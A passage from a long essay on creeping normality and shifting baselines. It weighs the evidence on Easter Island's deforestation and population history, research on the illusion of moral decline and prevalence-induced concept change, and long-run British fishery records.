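Moore and colleagues provide good evidence that unusual temperatures come to seem normal in the sense that people expect them. But people may not think the weather ought to be this way, and the negative tone of their posts suggests that they still dislike it.

The study gives no evidence that people fail to perceive the change over decades, and the surveys suggest that most Americans know about it, from experience or the news. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone acted. They suggest how fading surprise could lead to inaction, because governments tend to adopt new policies when an issue has the public's attention, and heat that no longer seems remarkable may not hold it for long. Sansone's British respondents became more concerned about the climate over six years, but only some of their everyday habits became greener, while others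 hardly changed.

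## Easter Island and the claim that societies do not see collapse coming

The best-known story of creeping normality is about Easter Island, a volcanic island of 164 km² in the south-eastern Pacific, famous for its giant stone statues, or moai. Its Polynesian inhabitants call it Rapa Nui. It once had an extensive palm forest, but Dutch sailors who landed in 1722 found hardly any trees. Jared Diamond argued that the islanders had destroyed the forest, that their society collapsed as a result, and that the trees disappeared too slowly for anyone to notice. There is very good evidence that the forest disappeared, but the evidence for a collapse before Europeans arrived now looks weak, and there is almost no evidence about what the islanders noticed.

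### The last palm

In *Easter Island's End*, Diamond (1995) asked what the islanders were thinking when they cut down the last palm tree. He answered that there had probably been no decisive moment. In any one year, people would have seen one wood cleared and young trees growing in an abandoned garden elsewhere. Only older people could have compared the island with the one they knew as children. Their children could not have understood the comparison, just as Diamond's eight-year-old sons could not imagine the Los Angeles of 30 years earlier. The trees became fewer, smaller and less useful. By the time somebody felled the last palm old enough to bear fruit, palms had long stopped mattering to the economy, and nobody would have noticed the loss of the last sapling.

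This is a theory of generational amnesia in which the old tell the young about the past, but the young can't grasp what they hear. Diamond presents it as a guess, beginning with "I suspect", and his only evidence that the stories would have failed is the example of his own sons. On Curaçao and Bonaire, elders' stories seem to have kept fishers' baselines from shifting.

In the same passage, Diamond also writes that carvers, bureaucrats and chiefs, whose jobs depended on felling trees, would have overruled any islander who warned against it. This is a different explanation, because anyone who gave such a warning would have noticed the problem. Diamond doesn't say whether the forest disappeared mainly because people failed to see the loss or because those who saw it were overruled.

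In a 2003 lecture and in the book *Collapse* (2005), Diamond sorted such explanations into four kinds of failure:

| Kind of failure | Reasons Diamond gives | One of Diamond's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to anticipate a problem | No experience of it, forgotten experience, or a false analogy | Vikings in Iceland cleared land as they had in Norway, but the soil was much lighter and half of it eroded into the sea |
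| Failing to perceive it | An invisible cause, distant managers, or a slow trend hidden by fluctuations | Executives in Seattle may not know about weeds in their company's Montana forests |
| Failing to try to solve it | Self-interest, conflicting values, short-term needs, or denial | Poor fishers destroy reefs with dynamite and cyanide because their children need food today |
| Failing to solve it | The problem is too hard, or people do too little too late | Montanans can't get rid of leafy spurge, a weed with roots 20 feet deep |

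Creeping normality is a failure to perceive a problem. *Collapse* also uses the term "landscape amnesia" for slow changes in local scenery over decades, according to the study guide SuperSummary. In the lecture, however, Diamond uses Easter Island as an example of failing to try to solve a problem. He says much of the felling had a religious motive, because the islanders wanted logs to move and raise the statues at the centre of their cults. On this account, they may have seen the forest shrinking but valued the statues more than the trees.

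Self-interest could have had the same effect even without chiefs or statues. If nobody controls who may take wood from a forest, each person can reason that somebody else will cut any tree they spare. Everyone may then keep cutting even though they know the forest will disappear.

### Whether the forest disappeared

John Flenley and Sarah King counted pollen grains in layers of sediment and established that the island had lost its forest. For at least 30,000 years before people arrived, the island had a subtropical forest in which a now extinct palm was the most common tree. In later layers, grass pollen and charcoal replaced the tree pollen. Archaeology Magazine's *Invasive Rats May Have Contributed to Deforestation of Rapa Nui* (2025) gives an estimate of 15 million palms before settlement.

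Researchers still disagree about how fast the forest disappeared, which affects how easily people could have missed the change. In 1995 Diamond dated the first settlement to about the year 400 and the extinction of the palm to soon after 1400. *What really happened on Easter Island?* (Marshall, 2026) reports that most researchers now think permanent settlement began around 1200, although some argue for an earlier human presence from about 800.

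If the forest shrank at a constant percentage rate to 1 per cent of its original size over 1,000 years, someone looking back over 40 years would have seen 17 per cent of the trees disappear. If it took 450 years, from 1200 to 1650, the loss over 40 years would have been 34 per cent. Late settlement therefore makes Diamond's explanation harder to believe, although a third of a forest could still disappear without much fuss if people were turning it into fields.

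The real decline was probably not so steady. *Human Settlement and Landscape Anthropization of Remote Oceanic Islands* distinguishes catastrophic deforestation, which happens in a single clearing event, from progressive deforestation, in which smaller losses add up. Creeping normality could explain only the progressive kind. The sediments are a poor guide to the pace of deforestation because, as *A multi-decadal geochemical record from Rano Aroi (Easter Island/Rapa Nui)* (2021) points out, they have gaps, mixed layers and low time resolution.

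Hunt (2007) attributed the deforestation to both the islanders and the rats that came with them in their canoes. Using an ecological model, Hunt and Lipo (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui*, found that a single pair of rats could have multiplied to 11.2 million within 47 years, which would require the population to double about every two years. By eating 95 per cent of the palm seeds, the rats could have stopped the forest from regenerating where people cleared it.

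Critics such as Mieth and Bork have argued that rats mattered very little compared with people. The model shows only what rats could have done. But Diamond also partly blamed rats, because they had gnawed all of the dozens of old palm nuts researchers found in caves.

If rats did eat most of the seeds, Diamond's picture of the last palm is probably wrong. According to Binghamton University's *Rats played major role in Easter Island's deforestation, study reveals* (2026), the palm's Chilean relatives can live for up to 500 years and take about 70 years to bear fruit. A forest of such trees could look healthy for generations while producing almost no young ones. The last palms would then have been mostly large old trees, and people would have noticed felling them. They might more easily have missed the lack of seedlings, which doomed the forest much earlier. Possibly nobody felled the last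 palm, because sheep may have eaten any remaining seedlings in the nineteenth century.

### Whether society collapsed because of it

Diamond thought that deforestation ruined the soil and left the islanders without large canoes for fishing. In his account, food ran short, war and cannibalism followed, and from about 1700 the population fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former size. His evidence for a larger earlier population was the number of archaeological sites and statues, from which archaeologists had estimated a peak of 7,000 people or more.

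Lipo and others dispute the first step. Lipo told Marshall that the palms were too floppy for canoes, and Binghamton University reports his view that people walked the statues upright with ropes instead of rolling them on logs. The islanders' crops needed open ground, so clearing trees could have increased the food supply. But porpoise bones disappeared from the island's rubbish heaps around 1500, which Diamond took as a sign that nobody could build seagoing canoes any more. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues reject the population collapse in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024), but they too say that a shortage of wood for canoes ended long voyages. So even without mass deaths, the islanders may have suffered an important loss when they could no longer build seagoing canoes.

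Nobody counted Easter Island's inhabitants before 1722. European visitors later in that century put the population at between 1,500 and 3,000, so the size of any crash depends on how many people had lived there before.

One way to estimate this is to work out how many people the land could feed. The islanders grew sweet potatoes in rock gardens, where stones kept the soil moist and added nutrients. An earlier satellite survey estimated that these gardens covered 4.9 to 21.1 km², and other researchers used it to argue that the island could have supported over 16,000 people. Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, repeated the survey with shortwave infrared images, which better distinguish gardens from roads and lava. They trained a computer model on gardens that archaeologists had identified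 on the ground, removed obvious errors by hand, and found only 0.76 km² of gardens.

With the same assumptions about crop yields, these gardens could have fed between 716 and 3,901 people, or about 2,000 on average. Davis and colleagues add half as much again for fish and other crops, which brings the total to about 3,000 and matches the European estimates. Adding half to the highest figure gives about 5,900, so the gardens could have supported twice as many people as the Europeans saw, but probably not 16,000. The satellite also can't detect gardens that modern building and farming have destroyed. Davis and colleagues estimate that this activity has disturbed about 25 km² of the island, though they doubt that many gardens were there.

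Radiocarbon dates give a rough record of population change. More people leave more charcoal and food waste, so archaeologists add up the probable ages of many samples and treat the peaks as periods of higher population. In *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020) did this with 244 dates and found several declines, some of them before European contact. They linked the declines to long-term effects of climate on how many people the island could feed.

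In *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues (2021) argue that the method produced these declines. The curve that converts radiocarbon ages into calendar years is steep for part of the fifteenth century, and a common way of processing the dates turns this into a false peak followed by a false fall. They add that Lima and colleagues treated one settlement as about 15 sites and included about 70 dates from ceremonial places, which may be weak evidence of population size.

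DiNapoli and colleagues used 201 dates from 47 locations and modelled the population from year to year:

N_t = N_{t−1} × exp(r × [1 − N_{t−1}/K_{t−1}])

The researchers modelled the island's population using its maximum growth rate and the number of people the island could support. They tested four versions, in which that limit stayed constant, varied with palm cover, varied with the climate, or varied with both. For each version, they tried 250,000 combinations of parameters, simulated the radiocarbon dates each would produce, and kept the 1,000 combinations whose dates were closest to the real ones. In all four versions, the population grew until Europeans arrived.

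The choice of model partly determines this result. If carrying capacity is constant and growth is slow, a population that starts below that capacity can't fall. In the other versions, only a change in palm cover or climate can cause a decline, so none of the models can represent a war that killed half the islanders. The real dates do fit these models without a crash, but DiNapoli and colleagues admit that they had too few dates even to tell the four versions apart, so they could probably have missed a modest decline.

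Better evidence comes from the genomes of 15 islanders, which Moreno-Mayar and colleagues sequenced. The islanders had probably been born before the disasters of the 1860s, and their remains had reached a Paris museum by 1935. In a small population, chance makes some combinations of genetic variants unusually common, and these gradually break up over later generations. Researchers can therefore estimate past population size from the combinations that remain.

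The researchers simulated histories with and without a second fall in population after the island's settlement. The history that best matched the genetic data had no second fall, and they could reject any fall that left half the population or less. Smaller declines are harder to exclude, and with another genetic measure they could rule out only falls that left a fifth or less. The timing is also approximate. They estimated that the population was lowest about 800 years before the people studied were born. That is around the year 1000, earlier than the usual date for settlement.

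Although this study used only 15 genomes, it is important because it drew on a different kind of evidence and came from a different team. DiNapoli, Hunt and Lipo all worked on both the radiocarbon models and the garden survey, so those two papers are less independent than they look. Together, the evidence makes a crash as large as Diamond described very unlikely, but the population could still have fallen by perhaps a quarter.

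A much worse collapse came after Europeans arrived. In the 1860s Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped about a third of the population, and few of the captives returned. Smallpox then reduced the islanders to about 110, or about one in 27 if there had been 3,000 before. Eyre (2026), in *Rapa Nui's Ruin Wasn't 'Ecocide.' Stop Blaming The Victims*, argues that the colonisers also persuaded the world to blame the islanders for the collapse. Creeping normality does not explain this collapse, because it was sudden and violent.

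### The case for an earlier crisis

Some researchers still think that the island suffered a crisis before 1722. Flenley and the archaeologist Paul Bahn wrote a book about Easter Island that covers what Diamond called "the frightening collapse of its society" in his review for The New York Review of Books. Flenley's pollen work is still the basic evidence that the island lost its forest. But pollen can't show how many people lived there, and the book came out long before the genetic study and the new garden survey.

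The ecologist Valentí Rull puts more weight on drought. As DiNapoli and colleagues summarise Rull's view, dry periods disrupted society, ended monument building and drove people from the coast to the crater lake at Rano Kau. They reply that most of their radiocarbon dates come from coastal settlements and show no such decline, and that people could have relied on groundwater near the shore.

There is now better evidence for the drought itself. In *Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui during the decline of megalithic monument construction*, Stein, Curtin and colleagues, including Rull, reconstructed past rainfall from hydrogen in ancient leaf waxes. In the accompanying dataset, *Data from: Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui*, they estimate that annual rainfall between 1550 and 1720 was 600 to 800 mm lower than in the previous three centuries. Monument building declined over the same period.

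Columbia Climate School's *What Really Happened on Easter Island?* (2025) presents the drought results as a challenge to the story of collapse. In the abstract of an April 2026 talk, Columbia University's *Prolonged Drought and Socioecological Transition on Rapa Nui (Easter Island)* (2026), William D'Andrea, another member of the research team, calls the story of overexploitation discredited. A 170-year drought would be a good candidate for a shifted baseline, since by 1650 nobody alive could remember the wetter centuries, but there is no evidence of what people thought about the rain either.

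### Whether the islanders failed to notice

The historian Joseph Tainter doubted that mismanaging the environment had destroyed ancient societies, because he thought a complex society would see its resources running out and act. Diamond replied that these societies clearly had mismanaged their environments. Even if that were true of Easter Island, it would show only that people did not stop the damage, not that they failed to see it.

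A treeless island is consistent with several very different states of mind:

| What may have happened | Did people notice the loss? | What evidence could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Each generation took the remaining trees as normal | Not the full loss | Early records of islanders denying there had ever been a forest |
| Powerful people wanted the wood | Yes | Traditions about disputes over felling |
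| Families wanted fields more than palms | Yes | Crops on the land as soon as the trees came down |
| People tried to save the palms, but rats ate the seeds | Yes | Signs of tended groves or bans on felling |

The more damage rats could do whether or not the islanders noticed the forest's decline, the weaker the loss of the forest is as evidence of what they saw. To take invented numbers, suppose someone first thinks it equally likely that the islanders noticed or failed to notice. If the forest had a 90 per cent chance of disappearing when they failed to notice and an 80 per cent chance when they noticed, learning that it disappeared should raise the probability that they failed to notice only from 50 to 53 per cent.

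Direct evidence would have to come from the islanders, who left no written histories that researchers can use. Early visitors recorded some of their traditions, but Hunt warns that the accounts contradict one another. A few clues suggest that the islanders knew about at least some of the changes. Diamond wrote in 1995 that they claimed to remember visiting a reef 260 miles away, far beyond the range of the leaky canoes the Dutch saw. If the tradition is genuine, they had not forgotten that their people once travelled much further. Diamond uses it to show that earlier islanders must have had better boats, but it also counts against the idea that the young could not make sense of stories about the past.

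Another clue is the Polynesian word *rakau*, meaning "tree" or "wood", which on the island also meant "riches", according to PBS's *The Fate of Easter Island*. The word may have gained this sense because people felt the shortage of wood, but a word for wood could easily come to mean "riches" wherever wood was useful.

The rock gardens are more informative. People who carry stones into their fields to improve the soil must have noticed something about how their crops grew. But they may have learned by trial and error, without knowing that the soil used to be better, so the gardens don't show that they remembered an earlier baseline. The gardens also don't show that anyone regretted losing the forest. In lectures reproduced in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024), Diamond grants that many traditional societies knew their surroundings far better than most modern people do. That makes it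 odd to assume that Easter Islanders could lose a forest without realising it.

### Japan and Greenland

In the 2003 lecture, Diamond lists eighteenth-century Japan among the societies that recognised the danger of deforestation and successfully managed or replanted their forests. EBSCO's *Collapse (book)* describes Japan under the Tokugawa regime, which ruled from 1603 to 1867, as Diamond's example of a top-down solution, in contrast to the decentralised approach of New Guinea's tribes. A forest protection policy is much better evidence of what people noticed than surviving trees are, because somebody must have seen a reason to adopt it. But Japan's success doesn't show that noticing is enough, because its rulers could impose rules on the whole country. An Easter Islander who saw the problem might have had no power over the neighbours and certainly could not have controlled the rats.

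Norse Greenland is a more plausible case of a society failing to notice a slow change. The medieval settlements there disappeared, for reasons researchers still dispute. Diamond thinks the settlers had difficulty recognising that the climate was slowly cooling, because temperatures also varied from year to year.

Simple statistics support him on this point. If the temperature falls by g degrees a year and individual years vary around the trend with a standard deviation of σ, a person with perfect records would need roughly

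T = (48σ²/g²)^(1/3)

years before the trend was twice as large as its standard error. With σ at 1°C and g at 0.01°C, that is 78 years. The settlers had no thermometers and would have needed longer, unless the cooling came in sudden steps. A forest varies much less from one year to the next, so the same argument is weaker for Easter Island. Even in Greenland, old people could have remembered milder winters and still had no way to get through the harder ones.

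## When people see a decline that did not happen

An illusory decline is a widely shared belief that something has worsened when the available measures show no worsening. The old fisher who remembered catches that the ledger never recorded had a memory illusion. If the whole village had shared that belief, it would have been an illusory decline. The best-studied example concerns morality. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) argue that people around the world mistakenly believe others have become less kind and honest.

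### Seventy years of reported decline

Mastroianni and Gilbert began with old opinion polls. They found 177 questions about whether other people's morality had changed, which pollsters had put to a total of 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, most respondents reported a decline. (A Prindle Institute commentary (2023) misreports this as 84 per cent of people, which is a much stronger claim.) Americans were about as likely to report a decline in 2019 as in 1949. In polls taken in 59 other countries between 1996 and 2007, majorities reported a decline on 86 per cent of the questions.

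The respondents were doing more than grumbling, since they reported more decline when a question covered a longer period and made exceptions for some obvious improvements. For example, 59 per cent said that the treatment of African Americans had got better.

The old polls could not show how large a decline people perceived, so the researchers ran new surveys. They asked Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in particular years. In one group of 698 people, the average rating was 4.91 for 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020. Both liberals and conservatives perceived a decline, though conservatives perceived a larger one.

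In another survey, 319 people rated the adults of 2005 and the adults of 2020. They also gave separate ratings to people who were adults in both years and people who were adults in only one. The respondents thought that individuals had become worse with age and that worse people had replaced better ones.

Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked for poll questions about the present that didn't ask for a comparison with the past, such as whether people mostly try to be helpful or whether the respondent was treated with respect yesterday. They found 107 such questions that pollsters had put to Americans at least ten years apart, with 4.5 million respondents between 1965 and 2020. If morality had been falling, the answers should have got worse. But on average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in answers, and even less in other countries. They conclude that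 the decline is probably an illusion.

### Friends and ancestors

People perceive less decline, or none, in two situations. The first is when they judge people they know. In one survey, 283 Americans were asked about the people in their "personal worlds", such as relatives, friends and colleagues. They thought the people they had known in both 2005 and 2020 had improved by 0.23 points, but that individuals in general had got worse by 0.15 points. They still rated the younger people who had entered their lives below the older people who had left, but the gap was about half as large as it was for people in general.

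This survey is the weakest of the set. The researchers excluded more than 200 of the 500 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. When they included everyone, the perceived decline among people in general was no longer significant, but the perceived improvement among acquaintances was significant.

The second exception is the time before people were born. Another 387 Americans rated five points in time:

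| Time | Average rating of people in general |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the respondent's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before the respondent's birth | 5.14 |
| Year of the respondent's birth | 5.13 |
| Year the respondent turned 20 | 4.96 |
| 2021 | 4.27 |

On average, people thought morality had held steady until about the time they were born and had been falling since. Respondents of different ages can't all be right, because a 25-year-old dates the start of the decline 40 years later than a 65-year-old does.

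### How bad memories fade

Mastroianni and Gilbert explain the illusion by combining two well-known biases. People pay more attention to bad behaviour than to good, and they see plenty of it in the news, so the present looks bad. Bad memories also fade or soften more than good ones over time, so the past looks better than it did at the time.

An invented example shows how this could work. A person hears about 100 acts by strangers in a year, 60 bad and 40 good, and judges the year by subtracting the bad from the good, which gives −20. Twenty years later, the good memories have kept 60 per cent of their force and the bad ones only 30 per cent, so the remembered score is 24 − 18 = +6. If the person hears about another 60 bad acts and 40 good ones in the current year, it will score −20 and look much worse than the old one, although strangers' behaviour has not changed.

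The same arithmetic can make friends seem to have improved. If 70 of their acts are good and 30 are bad, the present scores +40, while the remembered past scores 42 − 9 = +33. People have no memories from before they were born that could fade, so they have no reason to see a trend in that period.

Separate evidence supports the memory half of this account. Walker, Skowronski and Thompson, in *Life Is Pleasant—and Memory Helps to Keep It That Way!*, review studies in which the feelings attached to unpleasant events faded faster than those attached to pleasant ones. A related effect is rosy retrospection, in which people remember an experience as better than they found it at the time. Mitchell, Thompson and colleagues (1997), in *Temporal Adjustments in the Evaluation of Events*, questioned people before, during and after a trip to Europe, a Thanksgiving holiday and a three-week bicycle tour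 of California. People expected to enjoy each event more than they did, and within days they remembered it more fondly than they had experienced it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Vacation*, 5 per cent of the cyclists expected to be disappointed, 61 per cent said during the tour that they were, and 11 per cent remembered being disappointed as little as a week later.

Unlike most surveys of the past, these studies include a record of what people said at the time. But people choose their holidays and look forward to them, which may encourage them to remember the trips fondly. The effect isn't universal either. In a later study, 46 students on spring break remembered the holiday as both more pleasant and more unpleasant than they had found it.

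The account also does not easily explain the ratings in the table. Nobody remembers the year of their birth, yet respondents rated it higher than the year they turned 20. They also rated the decades before their birth about 5.1, well above the midpoint of the scale, although people with no information might be expected to guess near the middle. Perhaps they relied on their parents' stories, or on a general belief that people used to be better. Mastroianni and Gilbert say only that their mechanism is a viable candidate and that the illusion surely has several causes.

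### Rarer problems and wider categories

People can also misjudge a trend even when they remember the past correctly, if what they count as a problem changes. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked them whether each dot was blue. For half of the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range stayed at 50 per cent. For the others, after the first 200 dots, it fell in stages to 6 per cent. As blue dots became rare, these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

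Six more experiments varied the design. The effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become less common, told them to be consistent, or offered $10 to the most consistent. It was about as strong when the share of blue dots fell all at once. When students judged computer-generated faces, they began to see neutral expressions as threatening once threatening ones became rare.

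The last experiment came closest to moral judgement. The researchers asked 84 students to approve or reject 240 proposals for scientific studies. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. When clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4 per cent, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

This kind of widening could hide an improvement. Suppose that out of every 100 proposals, 30 are clearly unethical and 60 are ambiguous, and a reviewer rejects all of the clearly unethical ones and a quarter of the ambiguous ones, for a total of 45. Later only 10 are clearly unethical, but the reviewer now rejects half of the 60 ambiguous ones, for a total of 40. Clearly unethical proposals have fallen by two-thirds, but rejections have fallen by only a ninth. If the reviewer rejected three-quarters of the ambiguous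 proposals, the total would rise to 55, and the reviewer would think ethics had declined when they had improved. The experiments show that people widen categories, but not that they do so enough to make an improvement look like a decline outside the laboratory.

The effect also depends on whether people find out when they are wrong. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online with 51 people in the analysis. Without feedback, people widened their category of blue, as before. When told after each dot whether they were right, they narrowed it and missed more blue dots. People without feedback may notice that they keep answering "not blue" and try to compensate. With feedback, they learn that most of their mistakes are false alarms, so they become stricter.

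There is stronger evidence that people narrow a category as examples of it become rarer than that they widen it. The meta-analysis *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* found that feedback makes people more inclined to miss rare targets. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices to pick out abnormal blood cells. Those who began with feedback became stricter about which cells they called abnormal as such cells became rarer, and when the feedback stopped, their standard stopped shifting. The paper's review of earlier work describes widening as weaker and less consistent than the tendency to miss rare targets, and most reliable where there is no clear standard, as with shades of blue.

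Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, note that people widen their categories when judging women's body size but not men's. They also trained a small neural network on the task, and it drifted towards the more common category instead. But the network learned from correct labels, so its behaviour is a poor guide to people who never learn whether they were right. People rarely find out whether a remark was really rude, so categories could plausibly widen in moral judgement.

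### What flat ratings can prove

Mastroianni and Gilbert's conclusion depends on people's ratings of the present staying flat, but a shifting baseline would also produce flat ratings during a real decline. Suppose kindness falls by 0.05 points a year, and people judge it against a standard that moves a fifth of the way toward the current level each year. After the first decade or so, people feel that others are about a quarter of a point less kind than normal (0.05 ÷ 0.2). Their answers hardly change from then on, even though kindness falls by 2.5 points over 50 years.

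Standards of behaviour do change. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies and compared the results with data from 20 years earlier. People had become more tolerant of most everyday behaviour but less tolerant of the most vulgar and inconsiderate acts. A shifting standard could therefore hide a change in either direction. For example, if people now object to rudeness they used to let pass, their ratings could stay flat while behaviour improves.

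Mastroianni and Gilbert anticipate this objection. They accept that people in Los Angeles might have called the traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022 even though it had grown, but reply that most of their questions were about specific behaviour, such as whether the respondent had let a stranger go ahead in a queue in the past year. The meaning of "stranger" or "queue" is unlikely to have shifted enough to hide a real change.

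That reply works well for queues but less well for concepts that should stay fixed. Levari's team, which included Gilbert, gives "assault" as an example of such a concept and warns that it might not stay fixed. In one of their experiments, people called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue as the share of blue dots rose. If the same happened with aggression, people might stop counting minor assaults when serious ones became more common.

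*Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raises a more basic problem with the time span. Only one of the questions about current morality goes back to the 1960s and three to the 1970s. Most cover roughly 2000 to 2015, so they can't test a decline that people have reported since 1949. The oldest question asks whether people are afraid to walk alone near their home at night. The share who said yes barely changed, from 34 to 37 per cent, although by the blog's figures violent crime is about 2.5 times as common as in the 1960s. Some people had moved to safer suburbs, so the question was a poor measure of crime, let alone of morality.

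The blog Astral Codex Ten also suspected, without being sure, that the paper's statistical measure made a large change look small. On one question from the 1970s, the share of Americans who thought most people could be trusted fell from about 45 to 30 per cent over some 50 years, yet the paper's method classed the change as negligible.

A short calculation supports the suspicion. If the share answering yes to a question moves steadily by d over the period, the year of the survey explains about

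(d² ÷ 12) ÷ (p × [1 − p])

of the variation in answers, where p is the average share. A fall from 45 to 30 per cent gives 0.8 per cent, because most of the variation is between people who answer in the same year. For a question that divides people about evenly, the paper's average of 0.3 per cent would allow a change of about 9 percentage points. The measure also treats rises and falls alike.

However, the paper's figures are evidence against a decline as large as the one people perceive. If ratings had fallen by half a standard deviation, roughly what respondents in the new surveys perceived over ten years, the year would have explained about 2 per cent of the variation. A fall that large should have been visible unless people's standards fell with it.

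### Six decades of cooperation games

Records of what people do avoid the problem of shifting standards. In 2022 Mingliang Yuan and colleagues published a meta-analysis of social dilemmas, games in which each player does better by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. Progressive Charlestown's *Findings offer hope for efforts to address global challenges* (2022) reports that the meta-analysis covered 511 American studies between 1956 and 2017, with over 63,000 participants, and found a small, gradual rise in cooperation. Because a player either cooperates or does not, shifting standards can't make a fall in cooperation look like a rise.

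Mastroianni and Gilbert asked people to estimate how much cooperation had changed and paid them a bonus if they were accurate. According to PsyPost's *Psychologists have identified a pervasive illusion that has existed for at least* (2023), cooperation had risen by about 10 percentage points, but participants thought it had fallen by about 10. This is the best single piece of evidence for the illusion, because the belief and the record concern the same behaviour over the same years. It's less informative about memory, because hardly any participants could have known how students played these games in 1956. They were probably applying a general belief that people have got worse.

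*The Changing Nature of Cooperation Among Strangers in Chinese Society* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that cooperation also rose in China between 1999 and 2019, and faster than in the United States. The finding is based on 254 studies with 29,249 participants, according to *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024).

But the games measure only one kind of behaviour, mostly among students in laboratories. The mix of students may have changed as universities expanded, and later students may have understood the games better. People could also have become more cooperative with strangers in an experiment while becoming less honest at work or less helpful to their neighbours. The meta-analysis refutes the belief that cooperation in these games has fallen, and it makes a steep general decline in how people treat strangers less likely, but it can't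 show whether morality as a whole declined.

Part of the disagreement is about what morality includes. Astral Codex Ten found no questions about sex, religion, patriotism or hard work among the measures of current morality. Someone who learned in the 1940s that these were central to being good could correctly see a decline by that standard. The blog suggests that each generation judges later behaviour by the morality of its own youth, which would also explain why people date the decline from their birth. This resembles Kahn's view that a norm formed in childhood is hard to change. This argument is weaker against the new surveys, which mainly covered kindness and honesty, and the blog treats the claim more sympathetically in that narrower form.

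Mastroianni and Gilbert twice repeated their survey asking about 2000, 2010 and 2020 and got the same results, so the finding that people perceive a decline looks reliable. Handley-Miner and Travis M. (2024), in *Are people less moral than they used to be*, also see reasons to believe that everyday morality is stable or improving. The evidence supports this view for kindness and honesty since about 2000. It is much thinner for the past 70 years, and there are no comparable surveys for the 2,000 years that Mastroianni and Gilbert invoke by quoting the Roman historian Livy.

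### How one person can make both errors

The form of the question matters a great deal. "How honest are people today?" asks for a judgement against whatever standard the respondent now holds. "Are people less honest than they used to be?" requires a picture of the past, which may have become rosier with time. The answers could therefore look the same whether honesty is falling or not:

| What is happening | Ratings of the present, over the years | Comparison with the past |
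|---|---|---|
| Honesty is steady | Flat | Worse now, because bad memories have faded |
| Honesty is falling steadily | Flat, because standards fall too | Worse now, because it is |

A person can give both answers in one interview without noticing a conflict, because the first does not require thinking about the past. Still, people's comparisons with the past can be right. Americans soon stop commenting on unusual heat, but when the Pew Research Center asked them to compare the present with the past, most said that extreme weather had become more frequent.

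The kind of information people receive also affects whether they are more likely to see a false decline or miss a real one. Bad behaviour happens as events, which people notice and journalists report, but the gradual disappearance of a fish produces few events to report. People who learn about a subject through a stream of bad news are therefore more likely to see a false decline, while a loss that consists of things no longer happening is easier to miss. Direct experience can correct a false impression of decline, as it seems to when people judge their friends, but it can't reveal a loss that came before their time.

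Domains also differ in whether people find out if their judgments were right. A fisher can count baskets and a radiologist may learn from a biopsy, but nobody tells people whether their neighbours have become less kind. Without such a check, people can widen their definition of a problem as it becomes rarer, which hides progress, or narrow it as the problem grows, which is a form of creeping normality.

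The moral surveys also show that old and young people can report different amounts of decline even if nothing has declined. Older respondents reported more moral decline since their birth than younger ones did, but only because they were describing more years. Both groups reported the same decline per year. Dividing by the number of years would not help researchers on shifting baselines tell a false decline from a real one, because each generation also sees the same yearly loss in a steady real decline.

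Asking about one fixed year is a better test. In the northern Gulf of California, older fishers still reported a greater decline than younger ones, as we would expect if the younger fishers had lost knowledge of the past. In the moral surveys, people rated the decades before their birth as highly as the year they were born. If that holds for young respondents too, they have inherited the older generation's high baseline, whether or not it was ever true.

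## Records that hold a baseline when memory does not

In the fishing village, the harbour office recorded each catch at the time, so its ledger could correct the old fisher's memory, whether the fisher had forgotten a real decline or imagined one. A fisher who has worked for 20 years remembers only the last fifth of a century-long decline, but can read about the rest in the ledger. Someone who has got used to catching 40 baskets a day can still find the early entries that show 100.

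A record can hold a baseline only if it began early enough and kept measuring the same thing. People also have to compare the present with the oldest entries, not just recent ones. Real records often fall short in at least one of these ways.

### British trawlers since 1889

In 1885 a British government enquiry looked into complaints that trawlers were depleting fish stocks. It reached no firm conclusion because there were no fishery statistics, so it recommended collecting them. From 1889 officials recorded the landings at all the major ports of England and Wales. Thurstan, Brockington and Roberts (2010), in *The effects of 118 years of industrial fishing*, used these long-neglected figures to reconstruct the fishery for cod, haddock, plaice and other bottom-living fish.

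Total landings would have been misleading, because they more than tripled between 1889 and 1937 while the fleet grew, switched from sail to steam and travelled to more distant grounds. The researchers therefore divided each year's landings by the fleet's fishing power, which they measured in smacks, the sailing trawlers of the 1880s. Suppose ten smacks land 1,000 tonnes in a year, and later ten steam trawlers, each with the catching power of four smacks, land 2,000 tonnes. Landings have doubled, but landings per unit of fishing power have halved, from 100 tonnes to 50.

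On this measure, the fishery's productivity fell by 94 per cent between 1889 and 2007. Haddock fell more than 100-fold and halibut about 500-fold. The loss looks very different if the series starts later:

| Start of the series | Decline by 2007 |
|---|---|
| 1889 | 94% |
| 1903 | about 89% |
| 1983 | 5% |
| 1983, using scientists' estimates of the stocks instead | 43% |

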